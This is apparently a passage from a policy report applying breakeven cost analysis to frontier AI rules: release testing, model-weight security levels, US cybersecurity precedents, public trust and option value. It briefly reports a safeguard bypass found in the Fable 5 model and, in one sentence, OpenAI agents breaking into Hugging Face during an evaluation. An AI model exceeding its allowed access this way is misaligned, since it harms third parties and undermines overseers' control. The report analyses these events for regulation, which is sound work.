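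Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) describe the method and update the result in *What is Generative AI Worth?* They asked each user whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, picked at random. The share of users who refused each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value of a month's access. In March 2026 that average was $124.50, or $172 billion a year for 115 million users. A July 2026 survey, reported in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, raised the total to $183 billion.

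The average depends heavily on a minority of enthusiasts. Half of the users in March would have given up their chatbots for about $11 a month, while 12% refused even $500. The total may be too low, because the researchers counted no value above $500 and the survey leaves out what businesses gain when they build products on these models. It may also be too high, because people may name larger sums in a survey than they would insist on in practice.

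At $183 billion a year, 18 days without any AI chatbots would cost US consumers about $9 billion. Losing Fable 5 alone would cost much less. Only 18.7% of users in the March survey used Claude, and the average respondent used 2.6 products. People who used several tools did not value access significantly more than people who used one, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues think may mean the tools are close substitutes.

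For a rough estimate, suppose that Claude users account for 18.7% of the $183 billion and that Fable 5 made the tools 5% more valuable to them than the next best model would have. Losing it for 18 days would then cost about $84 million. The 5% is a guess, and no survey has measured how much value one new model adds.

| What is counted | Cost | 1 billion dollar loss | 100 billion dollar loss | 13 trillion dollar loss |
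|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and paperwork for one model | $1.6 million | 0.16% | 1 in 62,500 | 1 in 8 million |
| 18 days of Fable 5's assumed extra value to US consumers | $84 million | 8.4% | 0.084% | 1 in 155,000 |
| 18 days of all Anthropic's revenue | $2.3 billion | cannot break even | 2.3% | 1 in 5,600 |
| 18 days of all US consumer surplus from chatbots | $9 billion | cannot break even | 9% | 1 in 1,400 |

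The second row is probably closer to the social cost of the Fable 5 suspension than the third or fourth, although it omits business users. Even this low figure is about 50 times the cost of the tests.

### A rule that makes every release late

A testing mandate would affect every frontier model, not just one. Suppose it made each release 30 days late. Users would still get every improvement, but always a month later than they would have without the rule. If the value of AI to users grows steadily, the yearly cost of staying behind is:

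delay cost per year = yearly growth in value × delay in years

Consumer surplus grew by $67 billion between July 2025 and July 2026. If better models caused all of that growth, a 30-day delay would cost $67 billion × 30/365, or about $5.5 billion a year. But some of the growth came from new users, who might have started using chatbots anyway, and the value per user fell slightly between March and July. If better models caused a quarter of the growth, the delay would cost about $1.4 billion a year. To break even, the rule would then have to lower the annual probability of a $100 billion loss by 1.4 percentage points, or of a $13 trillion loss by about 1 in 9,300.

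Delaying a release also has some benefit, even if the tests find nothing. If a model adds 1 percentage point to the annual probability of a $100 billion loss, keeping it off the market for 30 days avoids an expected loss of about $82 million. This gain is one-time, and it disappears if people use an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

An agency can keep most of the safety benefit and avoid much of the delay by letting developers test while they are training the model or preparing the launch. It could also set a deadline for any government review, so that a slow reviewer does not hold up a safe model.

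### What a test has to change

Like a report, a test reduces risk only if it reveals a danger and the developer or the government then acts on it, for example by canceling the release, adding safeguards, or limiting access to trusted users.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion loss if its developer releases it as planned. The tests have a 40% chance of revealing the danger, and the response to that finding prevents the loss half the time. Multiplying the three probabilities, as with the steps of the reporting rule, shows that testing lowers the chance of the loss by 0.2 percentage points. This reduces the expected loss by $200 million, well over 100 times the cost of the tests.

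False alarms can change this result. If the tests wrongly flag one safe model in ten, and each false alarm causes a delay that costs $500 million, false alarms add about $50 million to the expected cost of testing each model. This raises the baseline at which the tests break even from 1 in 12,500 to about 1 in 390, or 0.26%. Spending a few million dollars more on better tests would be worthwhile if it prevented a small share of these false alarms.

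The Fable 5 case raises problems of both detection and response. Thousands of hours of testing before launch found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Within days of the launch, however, the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a narrower way around the safeguards. A model can therefore pass extensive tests and still have a flaw that alarms the government. Missing this flaw doesn't show that the tests were useless, since Anthropic had warned that such techniques would exist.

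Whether the suspension reduced risk depends on what attackers could have done with other models. Anthropic reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. If so, removing Fable 5 denied attackers very little. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but outsiders can check much of it because many of these models are publicly available.

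Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. The 18 days do not include this continuing burden on users. A full breakeven analysis would count it whether the developer added the safeguard before or after release.

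Limiting access to a model can sacrifice fewer of its benefits than withholding it from everyone. After the government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, the company first released it to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Limited release gives some users the benefits early while keeping the model from most people who might misuse it. It does less to prevent accidents, because a trusted company can also lose control of a model.

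A testing mandate may not help if the government has no practical way to act on a bad result. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that set the standard for blocking a dangerous model so high that critics doubted anyone would ever use it. Under such a standard, any benefit would have to come from changes developers made voluntarily after seeing the results. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft.

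### How much testing is proportionate

EU law requires regulators to keep the burden of a measure in proportion to its aim. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, apply this principle to model testing. The lead authors work at the Commission's AI Office, and several co-authors are RAND researchers. They explain that a required evaluation has to pass three legal tests:

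- It must be suitable, which means it provides enough information about the risk in question.
- It must be necessary, so no equally effective evaluation would impose a smaller burden.
- It must be balanced, meaning that its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

A suitable evaluation should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful changes in ability, relate closely to the particular risk, and follow sound measurement practice. Evaluations take money, computing and staff time, and can also be intrusive, for example by requiring access to sensitive parts of the model. Regulators should weigh this burden against the developer's size and capacity.

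Mougan and colleagues compare three ways to test whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. HonestCyberEval is the cheapest and makes the task easier by showing the model which sections of code contain planted flaws. BountyBench is closer to the conditions security experts work in but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to cost the most. A regulator could start with the cheapest test and require the others only if a model does well, because a model that fails when shown where to look is unlikely to succeed in a real attack.

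This approach can save a lot of money. Suppose the easy test costs $100,000 and the full set costs another $5 million. If 70% of models clearly fail the easy test, the average cost falls from $5 million to $1.6 million. The savings would be smaller at the frontier, where most models would probably pass the easy test and need the full set. Anthropic says that only the most skilled human experts can match Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting software flaws, so a regulator would learn almost nothing about it from an easy test.

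Proportionality differs from breakeven analysis in two ways. First, an evaluation fails the balancing test only when its burden clearly outweighs its benefit, so one that falls slightly short of breaking even could still be lawful. Second, the benefit is measured in information rather than avoided losses. A thorough, realistic test can score well and still prevent no losses if the developer would release the model whatever the result. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to weigh information against burden. They describe the burdens of the three cyber tests in words, without prices or hours, so an agency could not get the costs for a breakeven analysis from their paper.

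*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, by RAND researchers Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), makes a separate case for proportionate testing of models whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because it ran the model on servers it controlled. A developer can't recall weights that people have copied, so a test before release is worth more for these models. A false alarm may also be less harmful than a missed danger, because the developer can still publish the weights later.

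### Models that stay inside the company

Testing before release does not prevent harm that happens earlier. Huijts points out that the AI Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before a model reaches the market. A company can therefore use a model for its own work for months without meeting the Act's evaluation duty. An accident during testing may also fall outside the Act. One possible example is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

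A rule that requires testing before release doesn't cover the risk from the developer's internal use and testing, which limits how effective the rule can be. If that risk is 30% of the total, a rule that removes 20% of the rest removes only 14% of the total. Delaying a release can make this gap more important, because the developer may keep using the model internally during the delay. The tests can also be dangerous if they give a model powerful tools in an insecure environment.

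A rule could instead require tests before a company starts using a model widely in its own work. Consumers would lose little at first, since they would not have had the model yet, but the developer's research could slow down and later models might arrive late. People outside the company would find these delays hard to measure. Testing at this stage might be more beneficial than testing before release, because the company could discover that a model is dangerous before giving it access to the company's code and computers.

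## Security requirements for model weights

A developer can test a model, add safeguards and suspend accounts that misuse it, but a thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run it without any of these controls. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes RAND's explanation of why weights need special protection: they combine the results of expensive computing, data collection and research, and in some cases a thief could use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

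Many safeguards are part of the model weights, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary with the weights could remove these safeguards and distribute the unrestricted model widely. The developer could not recall copies of a stolen model, just as it cannot recall published weights.

Existing laws contain few detailed security requirements. The state laws let each developer set the level of protection in its safety plan, and the EU's AI Act includes a cybersecurity duty. A stricter mandate would set a minimum level of protection.

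### The five security levels

The usual scale for such a minimum comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for RAND in 2024. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer's weights and estimates which kinds of attackers could carry out each one, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. It then uses this analysis to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to a stronger attacker than the last. A developer at SL1 can keep out amateurs. SL3 is meant to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and SL5 the most capable states, even when the theft is a top priority for them.

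Under SL5, as *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes it, a developer's staff could use the weights only inside a SCIF, a room built for handling classified information. The weights would sit on a network with no outside connection. The developer would vet every piece of hardware that handled them and hire skilled attackers to try to steal the weights. It would almost certainly need help from national security agencies to do all this.

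Outsiders can't count how many developers meet each security level because, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, developers' current levels are not public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that some developers have committed to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. It also cites research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

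*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's list of the attackers its ASL-3 security standard covers: criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. The list leaves out states that design a new attack specifically for Anthropic. The company expected to need a higher standard against them later, but it has since rewritten the policy.

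Nobody appears to have published a reliable price for the higher security levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that they will need "substantial investments" in hardware, software, staff and buildings, but gives no sum. The first edition of the detailed *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) came out in May and calls for data center rules that preserve productivity, which suggests that much of the cost could come from slower research. If a developer had 1,000 researchers who each cost $1 million a year, and the restrictions wasted 5% of their time, it would lose $50 million a year, in addition to any spending on equipment.

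### Breakeven analysis in US cybersecurity rules

Federal agencies have faced a similar problem with pipelines, railroads and ports, where they can estimate the cost of better cybersecurity but not how many attacks it will prevent. Three recent rules are the closest precedents for a mandate to secure model weights.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) published the most complete breakeven analysis of this kind in November 2024, as part of a proposed rule. The rule would require pipeline operators and railroads to assess their cybersecurity every year, protect their critical systems, and plan how to respond to attacks. The proposal followed a ransomware attack in May 2021 that shut down 5,500 miles of fuel pipelines on the East Coast for a week.

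TSA's *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024) estimates the rule's total cost at about $308 million a year. For each industry, it divides the cost by an assumed loss per attack to find how often the rule would have to prevent an attack of that size to break even.

| Industry | Annual cost | Assumed loss per attack | The rule must prevent one attack every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight railroads | $98.2 million | $1 billion | 10 years |
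| | | $10 billion | 102 years |
| | | $20 billion | 204 years |
| Passenger railroads and transit | $125.7 million | $1 billion | 8 years |
| | | $2 billion | 16 years |
| | | $4 billion | 32 years |
| Pipelines | $83.7 million | $2 billion | 24 years |
| | | $10 billion | 120 years |
| | | $20 billion | 239 years |

TSA had some basis for these losses. For freight, it used the Association of American Railroads' estimate that a complete national shutdown could cost the economy more than $2 billion a day. For pipelines, it assumed that a widespread disruption could cost $1 billion to $2 billion a day. An attack that stopped all freight trains for five days would therefore match the loss in the middle freight row.

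TSA concluded that the benefits were likely to justify the costs, partly because of the "unquantifiable but real" risk of a catastrophe. But its tables don't show how often attacks of these sizes would happen without the rule, so a reader can't tell whether the rule could prevent enough of them to break even. If a $1 billion attack on freight railroads would happen only once in 50 years without the rule, the rule could not prevent one every ten years.

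TSA also counted the full cost of the program, including work that companies already did voluntarily or under its earlier emergency directives. It then repeated the analysis assuming that more companies already had some of the required protections. The cost for freight fell by a third, so the rule had to prevent a $1 billion attack only once every 15 years to break even. But as with voluntary safety plans, the added benefit falls too, so the rule may be no easier to justify.

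TSA considered a lighter rule that would have cost about $12 million a year. It would have covered incident reports, response plans and a few other duties, but left most protective measures voluntary. The full rule costs $296 million a year more, so to break even on the difference, it would have to prevent one additional $1 billion attack every 3.4 years. This threshold is much harder to meet than any in TSA's tables, although some attacks could cause more than $1 billion in damage.

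TSA does not appear to have finalized the rule. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, still describes it as a proposal in an undated article.

### The incident-reporting and maritime rules

In April 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed requiring companies in critical industries to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. According to CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), the rule would cover about 316,000 organizations and cost $244.6 million a year. CISA described the benefits qualitatively. Faster reports would let it warn other companies about an attack that was still spreading, and software makers could fix the flaws that attackers were using.

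Dividing CISA's cost by a $1 billion loss, as TSA did, shows that the rule would break even if the reports prevented one such incident about every four years. Smaller losses are probably a better test of this rule, because ordinary cyberattacks are common. CISA expected about 210,000 reports over its period of analysis, at a total cost of $2.6 billion, or about $12,400 per report. If the average incident costs $10 million, the rule breaks even by preventing one incident for every 800 reports.

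Almost half of the $2.6 billion is the government's cost. CISA planned to spend $115.9 million a year on the staff and technology to receive, analyze and share the reports. The Commerce Department left this kind of cost out of its estimate for its AI reporting rule. Congress gave CISA 18 months to turn its proposal into a final rule, but CISA missed the October 2025 deadline.

The maritime rule is the only one of the three in force. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* (2025) sets minimum cybersecurity requirements for US-flagged vessels, offshore facilities and many ports. The Government Accountability Office reports a cost of about $1.25 billion over ten years, and PolicyRisk's *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* (2025) puts the annual cost at $138.7 million. At that price, the rule breaks even if it prevents a $1 billion incident every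 seven years. It took effect on July 16, 2025, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Final Rule* (2025). Baker and Echols's *Understanding the Coast Guard's Cybersecurity Rule* (2025) explains that more duties follow from January 2026.

### What a weight-security mandate would have to prevent

The table applies TSA's method to a rule requiring frontier developers to protect their model weights. The three costs are illustrative and cover only what developers would spend beyond their existing security. Each cell shows how often, to break even, the rule would have to prevent a catastrophe caused with a stolen model.

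| Annual cost | 1 billion dollar loss | 100 billion dollar loss | 13 trillion dollar loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | one every 100 years | one every 10,000 years | one every 1.3 million years |
| $100 million | one every 10 years | one every 1,000 years | one every 130,000 years |
| $1 billion | one every year | one every 100 years | one every 13,000 years |

TSA's estimates give some support for the lowest cost. They range from $0.7 million a year for an average pipeline operator to $3.7 million for an average passenger railroad. At similar rates, five developers would together spend between about $4 million and $18 million a year. But TSA wanted protection mainly against ransomware and similar attacks, so these figures are more useful for the middle security levels than for SL5.

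A mandate costing $1 billion a year, split equally among five developers, would cost each $200 million a year. That is less than 0.5% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its May 2026 rate, but 40% of revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million a year. A mandate could avoid much of this burden by requiring the highest security only for models above a certain level of danger.

### The chance of theft and the chance of catastrophe

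An attack that shuts down a pipeline causes losses almost immediately, but a theft of model weights leads to a catastrophe only if someone uses the model to cause one, and they may fail or never try. The analysis therefore needs two probabilities: the annual chance of theft, which security can lower, and the chance that a theft leads to a catastrophe that would not have happened otherwise.

The second probability depends partly on what else the thief could use. If anyone can download a model that is almost as capable, stealing a better one adds little danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that closed models are more capable on average than those with published weights, so stealing one would usually give the thief some advantage.

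Theft also harms the developer. Closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a rival who obtained one could sell it without paying for the research. This **commercial loss** happens whether or not anyone misuses the model. Adding it gives:

required fall in annual chance of theft = cost / (commercial loss + chance of catastrophe after a theft × catastrophe loss)

The next table assumes that a theft causes a commercial loss of $500 million and has a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe. Preventing one theft is then worth $510 million if the catastrophe would cost $1 billion, $1.5 billion if it would cost $100 billion, and $130.5 billion if it would cost $13 trillion.

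| Annual cost | 1 billion dollar loss | 100 billion dollar loss | 13 trillion dollar loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.0% | 0.67% | 0.008% |
| $100 million | 20% | 6.7% | 0.08% |
| $1 billion | cannot break even | 67% | 0.8% |

The percentages are reductions in the annual chance that someone steals a frontier model. They are far larger than the required reductions in the chance of catastrophe, because only one theft in a hundred leads to a catastrophe. A $100 million mandate meant to prevent losses of $100 billion can break even only if the baseline chance of theft is at least 6.7% a year.

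There is little evidence about that baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Thefts may be rare, or they may not have come to light, because a state that stole weights would have good reason to keep quiet and the developer might not notice. The record also covers a period when models were less useful to an attacker than they are now.

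The $500 million may overstate the country's commercial loss, because sales that move to a US rival are not lost to society. Sales that move to a foreign company count for more under the 2003 Circular, which focuses on US residents.

The same formula shows whether a higher security level is worth its additional cost. Suppose that protection against criminals costs $10 million a year and protection against the most capable states costs $1 billion. The additional $990 million has to justify itself by preventing thefts that only those states could carry out. At a $13 trillion loss, it would have to reduce the annual chance of such thefts by about 0.8 percentage points. At a $100 billion loss, it would have to reduce that chance by 66 points.

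A state may also be less likely than a criminal group to hand a stolen model to terrorists, but more likely to use it in a cyberattack on a rival country. An agency should therefore estimate the chance of catastrophe separately for each type of thief instead of using 1% for all of them.

### What developers would pay for anyway

Developers already have a strong reason to protect their weights. *AI Security Priorities* points out that theft could endanger a developer's business and erase years of technological advantage. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI explains that it gives outside companies access to its most capable models through an online interface to keep control of the weights.

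A mandate is useful only for measures that developers would not buy for themselves. Take a measure that costs $10 million a year. With a commercial loss of $500 million, a developer gains from buying it if it lowers the chance of theft by more than 2 percentage points. If a theft also carries a 1% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, society gains from any reduction above 0.67 points. The mandate therefore adds something when the measure lowers the chance of theft by between 0.67 and 2 points:

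cost / (commercial loss + expected catastrophe loss) < fall in chance of theft < cost / commercial loss

For a $13 trillion catastrophe, the range runs from 0.008 to 2 points. Developers have almost no commercial reason to buy most of the measures in that range, because the public would bear nearly all the loss. This is the best economic argument for a mandate. A rule requiring only measures above 2 points would mostly add paperwork, since a careful developer would already have them.

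Real developers may not buy all the security that is in their own interest. They can underestimate the threat, or put off security work to release a model before a rival does. TSA made a similar argument about pipelines and railroads, quoting the National Cybersecurity Strategy's claim that the market "insufficiently rewards" owners who invest in preventing cyber incidents and often puts them at a disadvantage. If frontier developers behave the same way, a mandate could also help by requiring measures that would pay for themselves.

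An agency would have trouble telling which measures a mandate would add, because developers keep much of their existing security secret for good reasons.

### Why security buys time

Even perfect security would not keep a dangerous capability from others forever, because someone else can eventually build a similar model. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, analyzes this problem for RAND using an economic model in which each actor weighs the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. Once a developer has demonstrated the capability, that cost tends to fall as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More actors then find the capability worth acquiring, and the authorities have to watch or stop more of them.

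Sytsma concludes that controls can become less effective even if the policy stays the same. Export controls and limits on cloud computing raise the cost of acquiring a capability, but they delay its spread for a limited time and may not contain it permanently. Weight security should work in much the same way. It blocks theft, which may be the cheapest way to get a model, so a would-be thief would have to pay to build one.

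Suppose, for illustration, that reproducing a frontier model costs $400 million today and that the cost halves every year. If the weights are secure, an actor willing to pay $300 million would have to wait about five months, one willing to pay $50 million three years, and one willing to pay $5 million more than six years. Security would therefore delay a small criminal group much longer than a rich state, although keeping the state out costs far more.

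The delay could be shorter if a thief stole the developer's methods. In the example, a rival who learned enough to cut the initial cost from $400 million to $100 million would get the model two years earlier. RAND has also studied how to protect algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. A developer can keep weights in a few secure places, but its know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and employees' memories, so it is much harder to contain.

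The breakeven result also depends on how long the thief would otherwise have to wait for an equally capable model. The earlier table counted the whole 1% chance of catastrophe as a benefit of preventing a theft. Suppose instead that this risk is spread evenly over ten years and that the thief could get an equally capable model after one year. Preventing the theft would then avoid only a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. The next table recalculates the $100 million row on these assumptions. It keeps the commercial loss at $500 million because a stolen model probably does most of its commercial damage while it is new.

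| How long the $100 million mandate's protection lasts | 1 billion dollar loss | 100 billion dollar loss | 13 trillion dollar loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten years | 20% | 6.7% | 0.08% |
| One year | 20% | 17% | 0.7% |

For a $1 billion catastrophe, how long the protection lasts makes almost no difference because the commercial loss accounts for nearly all of the benefit. For a $13 trillion catastrophe, the mandate has to prevent almost ten times as many thefts to break even if protection is temporary than if it is permanent. That may still be achievable, but an agency that assumed permanent protection would badly overstate the benefit.

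The calculation leaves out the option value of the year gained, which gives governments and companies time to prepare. Sytsma recommends using that time to develop safeguards and defenses that will still work after the models have spread. He would focus on the other things someone needs to cause harm with an AI capability, since these may stay scarce for longer. For a biological weapon, they might include laboratory materials and equipment. A $100 million program to control those supplies would break even if it lowered the annual probability of a $100 billion loss by 0.1 percentage points, and it would keep its value after a second developer built the same model.

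## Valuing public trust and option value

Besides lowering the chance of a catastrophe, a frontier AI rule may increase public trust in AI. It may also have **option value**, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Both benefits can be real, but they are hard to check, so an agency that can't quite justify a rule by its effect on risk may be tempted to claim that trust or option value makes up the difference.

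### What "building trust" can mean

An agency that credits a rule with building trust could be making any of three claims:

- People value the assurance itself, as they might value a smoke alarm in a house that never burns.
- People who trust AI use it more, and they benefit from the additional use.
- The rule prevents an accident that would turn the public against every AI company, including the careful ones.

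Each claim needs its own evidence and leads to a different dollar value.

### Peace of mind

In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points since December 2025, and only 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported more regulation, and so did AI's heaviest users. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89% favored independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. Across 47 countries, 70% of people think AI needs regulation, while 43% think their own country's current laws are enough (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, 2025).

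A rule costing $50 million a year works out to about 15 cents for each of 340 million Americans. If the average person valued the peace of mind at 15 cents a year, the rule would break even without preventing any harm. The polls can't show whether people do, because pollsters asked whether they supported regulation, not how much they would pay for it. Reuters and Ipsos came closer in a September poll by asking about a trade-off. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll*, 73% thought that developing AI safely mattered more than keeping the US ahead of other countries, and 23% thought the reverse.

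Even a survey that did ask for a price could mislead. Someone who would pay 15 cents for a rule probably expects it to make her safer, and the analysis already counts that benefit as a lower chance of catastrophe. To measure peace of mind alone, the survey would have to ask what people would pay for a rule that didn't change the danger, and many would probably pay nothing.

A rule can reassure only the people who have heard of it and believe it works. In a poll of 1,001 Germans for a product-testing association, 72% had never heard of the EU's AI Act (The Decoder, *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act*). *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), found that 67% of US adults have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. But Navigator's respondents most trusted independent experts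 to regulate AI, and Gallup found that 72% of Americans want such experts to run safety tests. An independent audit with a published summary would therefore probably reassure more people than confidential reports to the Commerce Department, even if both reduced risk equally.

Rules about catastrophes may also fail to address people's main worries. DIGIT, a technology news site, describes a survey in which two thirds of the public had encountered some harm from AI, most often false information, financial fraud and deepfakes. A rule on biological weapons and loss of control would do little about these. In the same survey, 72% of people expected laws and regulations to make them more comfortable with AI, but they may have been thinking of laws against fraud.

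### Whether trust raises use

Americans have adopted chatbots quickly without trusting AI very much. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, although the question changed slightly. In the 2026 survey, 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years and 16% expected it to be good. Adults under 30 use AI more than older adults but were more pessimistic about it. Gillespie and colleagues found a similar gap worldwide, with 66% of people using AI regularly and only 46% willing to trust it.

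Those figures show that people will use AI without trusting it, but they might still use it more if they trusted it. In emerging economies, 57% of people trust AI and 80% use it regularly, compared with 39% and 58% in advanced economies. People in emerging economies are also more likely to consider AI regulation adequate. We would expect this pattern if good rules led to trust and trust led to use, but Gillespie and colleagues suggest another explanation, that AI offers greater relative benefits to people in emerging economies.

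Experiments can establish causation better than surveys, but the most relevant ones tested certification labels, not regulation. In three studies, *Beyond Black Boxes* found that a simple certification label raised both trust in an AI system and people's stated intention to use it. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, found a stronger effect when the stakes were high. Labels eased concerns about privacy more than concerns about performance. Another preregistered online experiment found that trust seals generally made no difference, although people who trusted the institution issuing the seal also trusted the AI more. Pew found low public confidence in the government, so a federal seal might have little effect. Stated intentions are also weaker evidence than actual behavior.

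### How much more use would cover the cost

The July 2026 estimate of what US consumers gain from AI chatbots, beyond what they pay, is $183 billion a year. Dividing $50 million by that figure gives the rise in use that would cover the rule's cost:

$50 million / $183 billion = 0.027%, or about 1 in 3,700

This assumes that new users gain as much as existing ones, but people who don't yet use chatbots probably value them less. The table shows how many new users the rule would have to attract at different values. The first two rows use the average and the median from the March 2026 survey, and the third uses a guess for someone with little interest in chatbots.

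| Yearly gain per new user | New users needed | Share of 115 million current users |
|---|---|---|
| $1,494 | 33,000 | 0.03% |
| $132 | 380,000 | 0.33% |
| $12 | 4.2 million | 3.6% |

The 0.027% in the third row is too small to check, even if it looks achievable. Chatbot use grew by 16 percentage points in about 18 months, and at that pace ordinary growth adds 0.027% more users in less than half a day. No survey could separate a rule's effect from that growth, so an agency would need some other reason to believe that the effect exists and is positive.

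It could also be negative. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, cites research finding that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, led about a third of the apps in Google's store to leave, and that consumer surplus in the app market fell by about a third. Users lost out even though people might have expected a privacy law to increase trust in apps. If a frontier AI rule reduced the value of chatbots by 0.1%, it would cost users $183 million a year, more than three times its compliance cost.

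### An accident that discredits every company

An accident at one company may lead people to abandon other companies' products too. If an accident cut the value that US consumers get from chatbots by 10% for a year, the loss would be about $18.3 billion. A rule costing $50 million would break even if it lowered the annual probability of such an accident by 0.27 percentage points. This spillover is also a reason not to leave safety to each company. A developer would lose its own customers after an accident but wouldn't bear its rivals' losses, so it has too little reason to prevent one.

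There is little evidence about how large such a loss would be. NDTV Profit reports that in September 2026, after a summer of widely reported security incidents, 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% a month earlier. The poll's margin of error was 3 percentage points, so the change could be due to chance. People have also been using chatbots more while thinking worse of AI, so a small drop in opinion might not reduce use at all.

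### Counting deaths and lost trust

The same accident can cause deaths and lead people to stop using AI. These losses are separate, so an agency may add them together. If an accident caused 10,000 deaths, valued at $100 billion, and $18.3 billion in losses to chatbot users, counting both would lower the risk reduction a $50 million rule needs to break even from 0.05 to 0.042 percentage points.

Suppose the agency then added $100 billion from a survey of what people would pay to avoid "a collapse of confidence in AI." Respondents would probably be thinking of the deaths that caused the collapse, so the agency would count those deaths twice. The required reduction would fall to 0.023 percentage points, even though the rule would do no more good than before.

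Lost use counts as a cost only if the products were worth using. If an accident reveals that a product is dangerous, customers who give it up are making a sensible choice. The agency should count only those who abandon safe products because of someone else's accident.

### Trust that AI has not earned

More trust in AI can do harm, and many users would benefit from trusting it less. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports that 66% of people in the 47-country survey relied on AI's output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% had made mistakes at work because of AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that using AI appears to increase people's confidence faster than their knowledge, based on a survey of 5,154 US adults by Katherine Ognyanova's team.

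A label that makes people trust a safe product would probably make them trust an unsafe one too. If a rule raised use of AI models by 1% without making them safer, an agency could claim $1.8 billion a year in additional consumer surplus. But some of the new users would have stayed away if they had known the facts, and they might be worse off for using the models. An agency should therefore count additional use as a benefit only to the extent that the rule makes the products better or gives people accurate information about them. A rule that makes incidents public could lower trust and still help people by steering them away from a bad product.

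### Paying to keep a choice open

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described a form of option value in 1974, in work on environmental decisions. They showed that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the ability to act differently as new information arrives has value, as *Metis AI* (2026) summarizes. The French economist Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year. For example, a government that leaves a forest standing this year can still cut it down next year, but it can't reverse the decision once the forest is gone. A small expected gain from cutting now may not justify doing so if the government will soon know more about what the forest is worth.

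Waiting is not the only way to keep a choice open. A government may have to spend money now to be able to act well later, and reporting rules are an example. Suppose a reporting rule costs $100 million over two years. If the danger is real, early warning prevents a 2% chance of a $100 billion loss, which is worth $2 billion. If the danger is not real, the reports are worth nothing. The rule breaks even when:

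chance that the danger is real × 2% × $100 billion = $100 million

An official who thinks the danger is probably imaginary can still support the reports if she gives it at least a 5% (1 in 20) chance of being real. For a $13 trillion loss, the required chance falls to about 1 in 2,600. For a $1 billion loss, the rule can't break even, because a 2% chance of that loss is worth only $20 million.

This calculation assumes that acting on a warning costs nothing. Suppose instead that preventing the loss requires a strict rule costing $500 million. The government can adopt the rule immediately, do nothing, or collect reports for two years and adopt the rule only if they show that the danger is real. The table gives the expected net benefit of each choice, assuming that the reports are always right and that no catastrophe happens during the two years.

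| Chance that the danger is real | Do nothing | Strict rule now | Reports first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | −$400 million | −$25 million |
| 10% | 0 | −$300 million | $50 million |
| 30% | 0 | $100 million | $350 million |
| 90% | 0 | $1.3 billion | $1.25 billion |

Collecting reports is the best choice when the chance is between 6.7% and 80%. At 30%, it is worth $250 million more than adopting the strict rule immediately, because it usually saves the government from imposing a costly and unnecessary rule. Above 80%, the reports are not worth their $100 million cost, since the government already knows enough to act.

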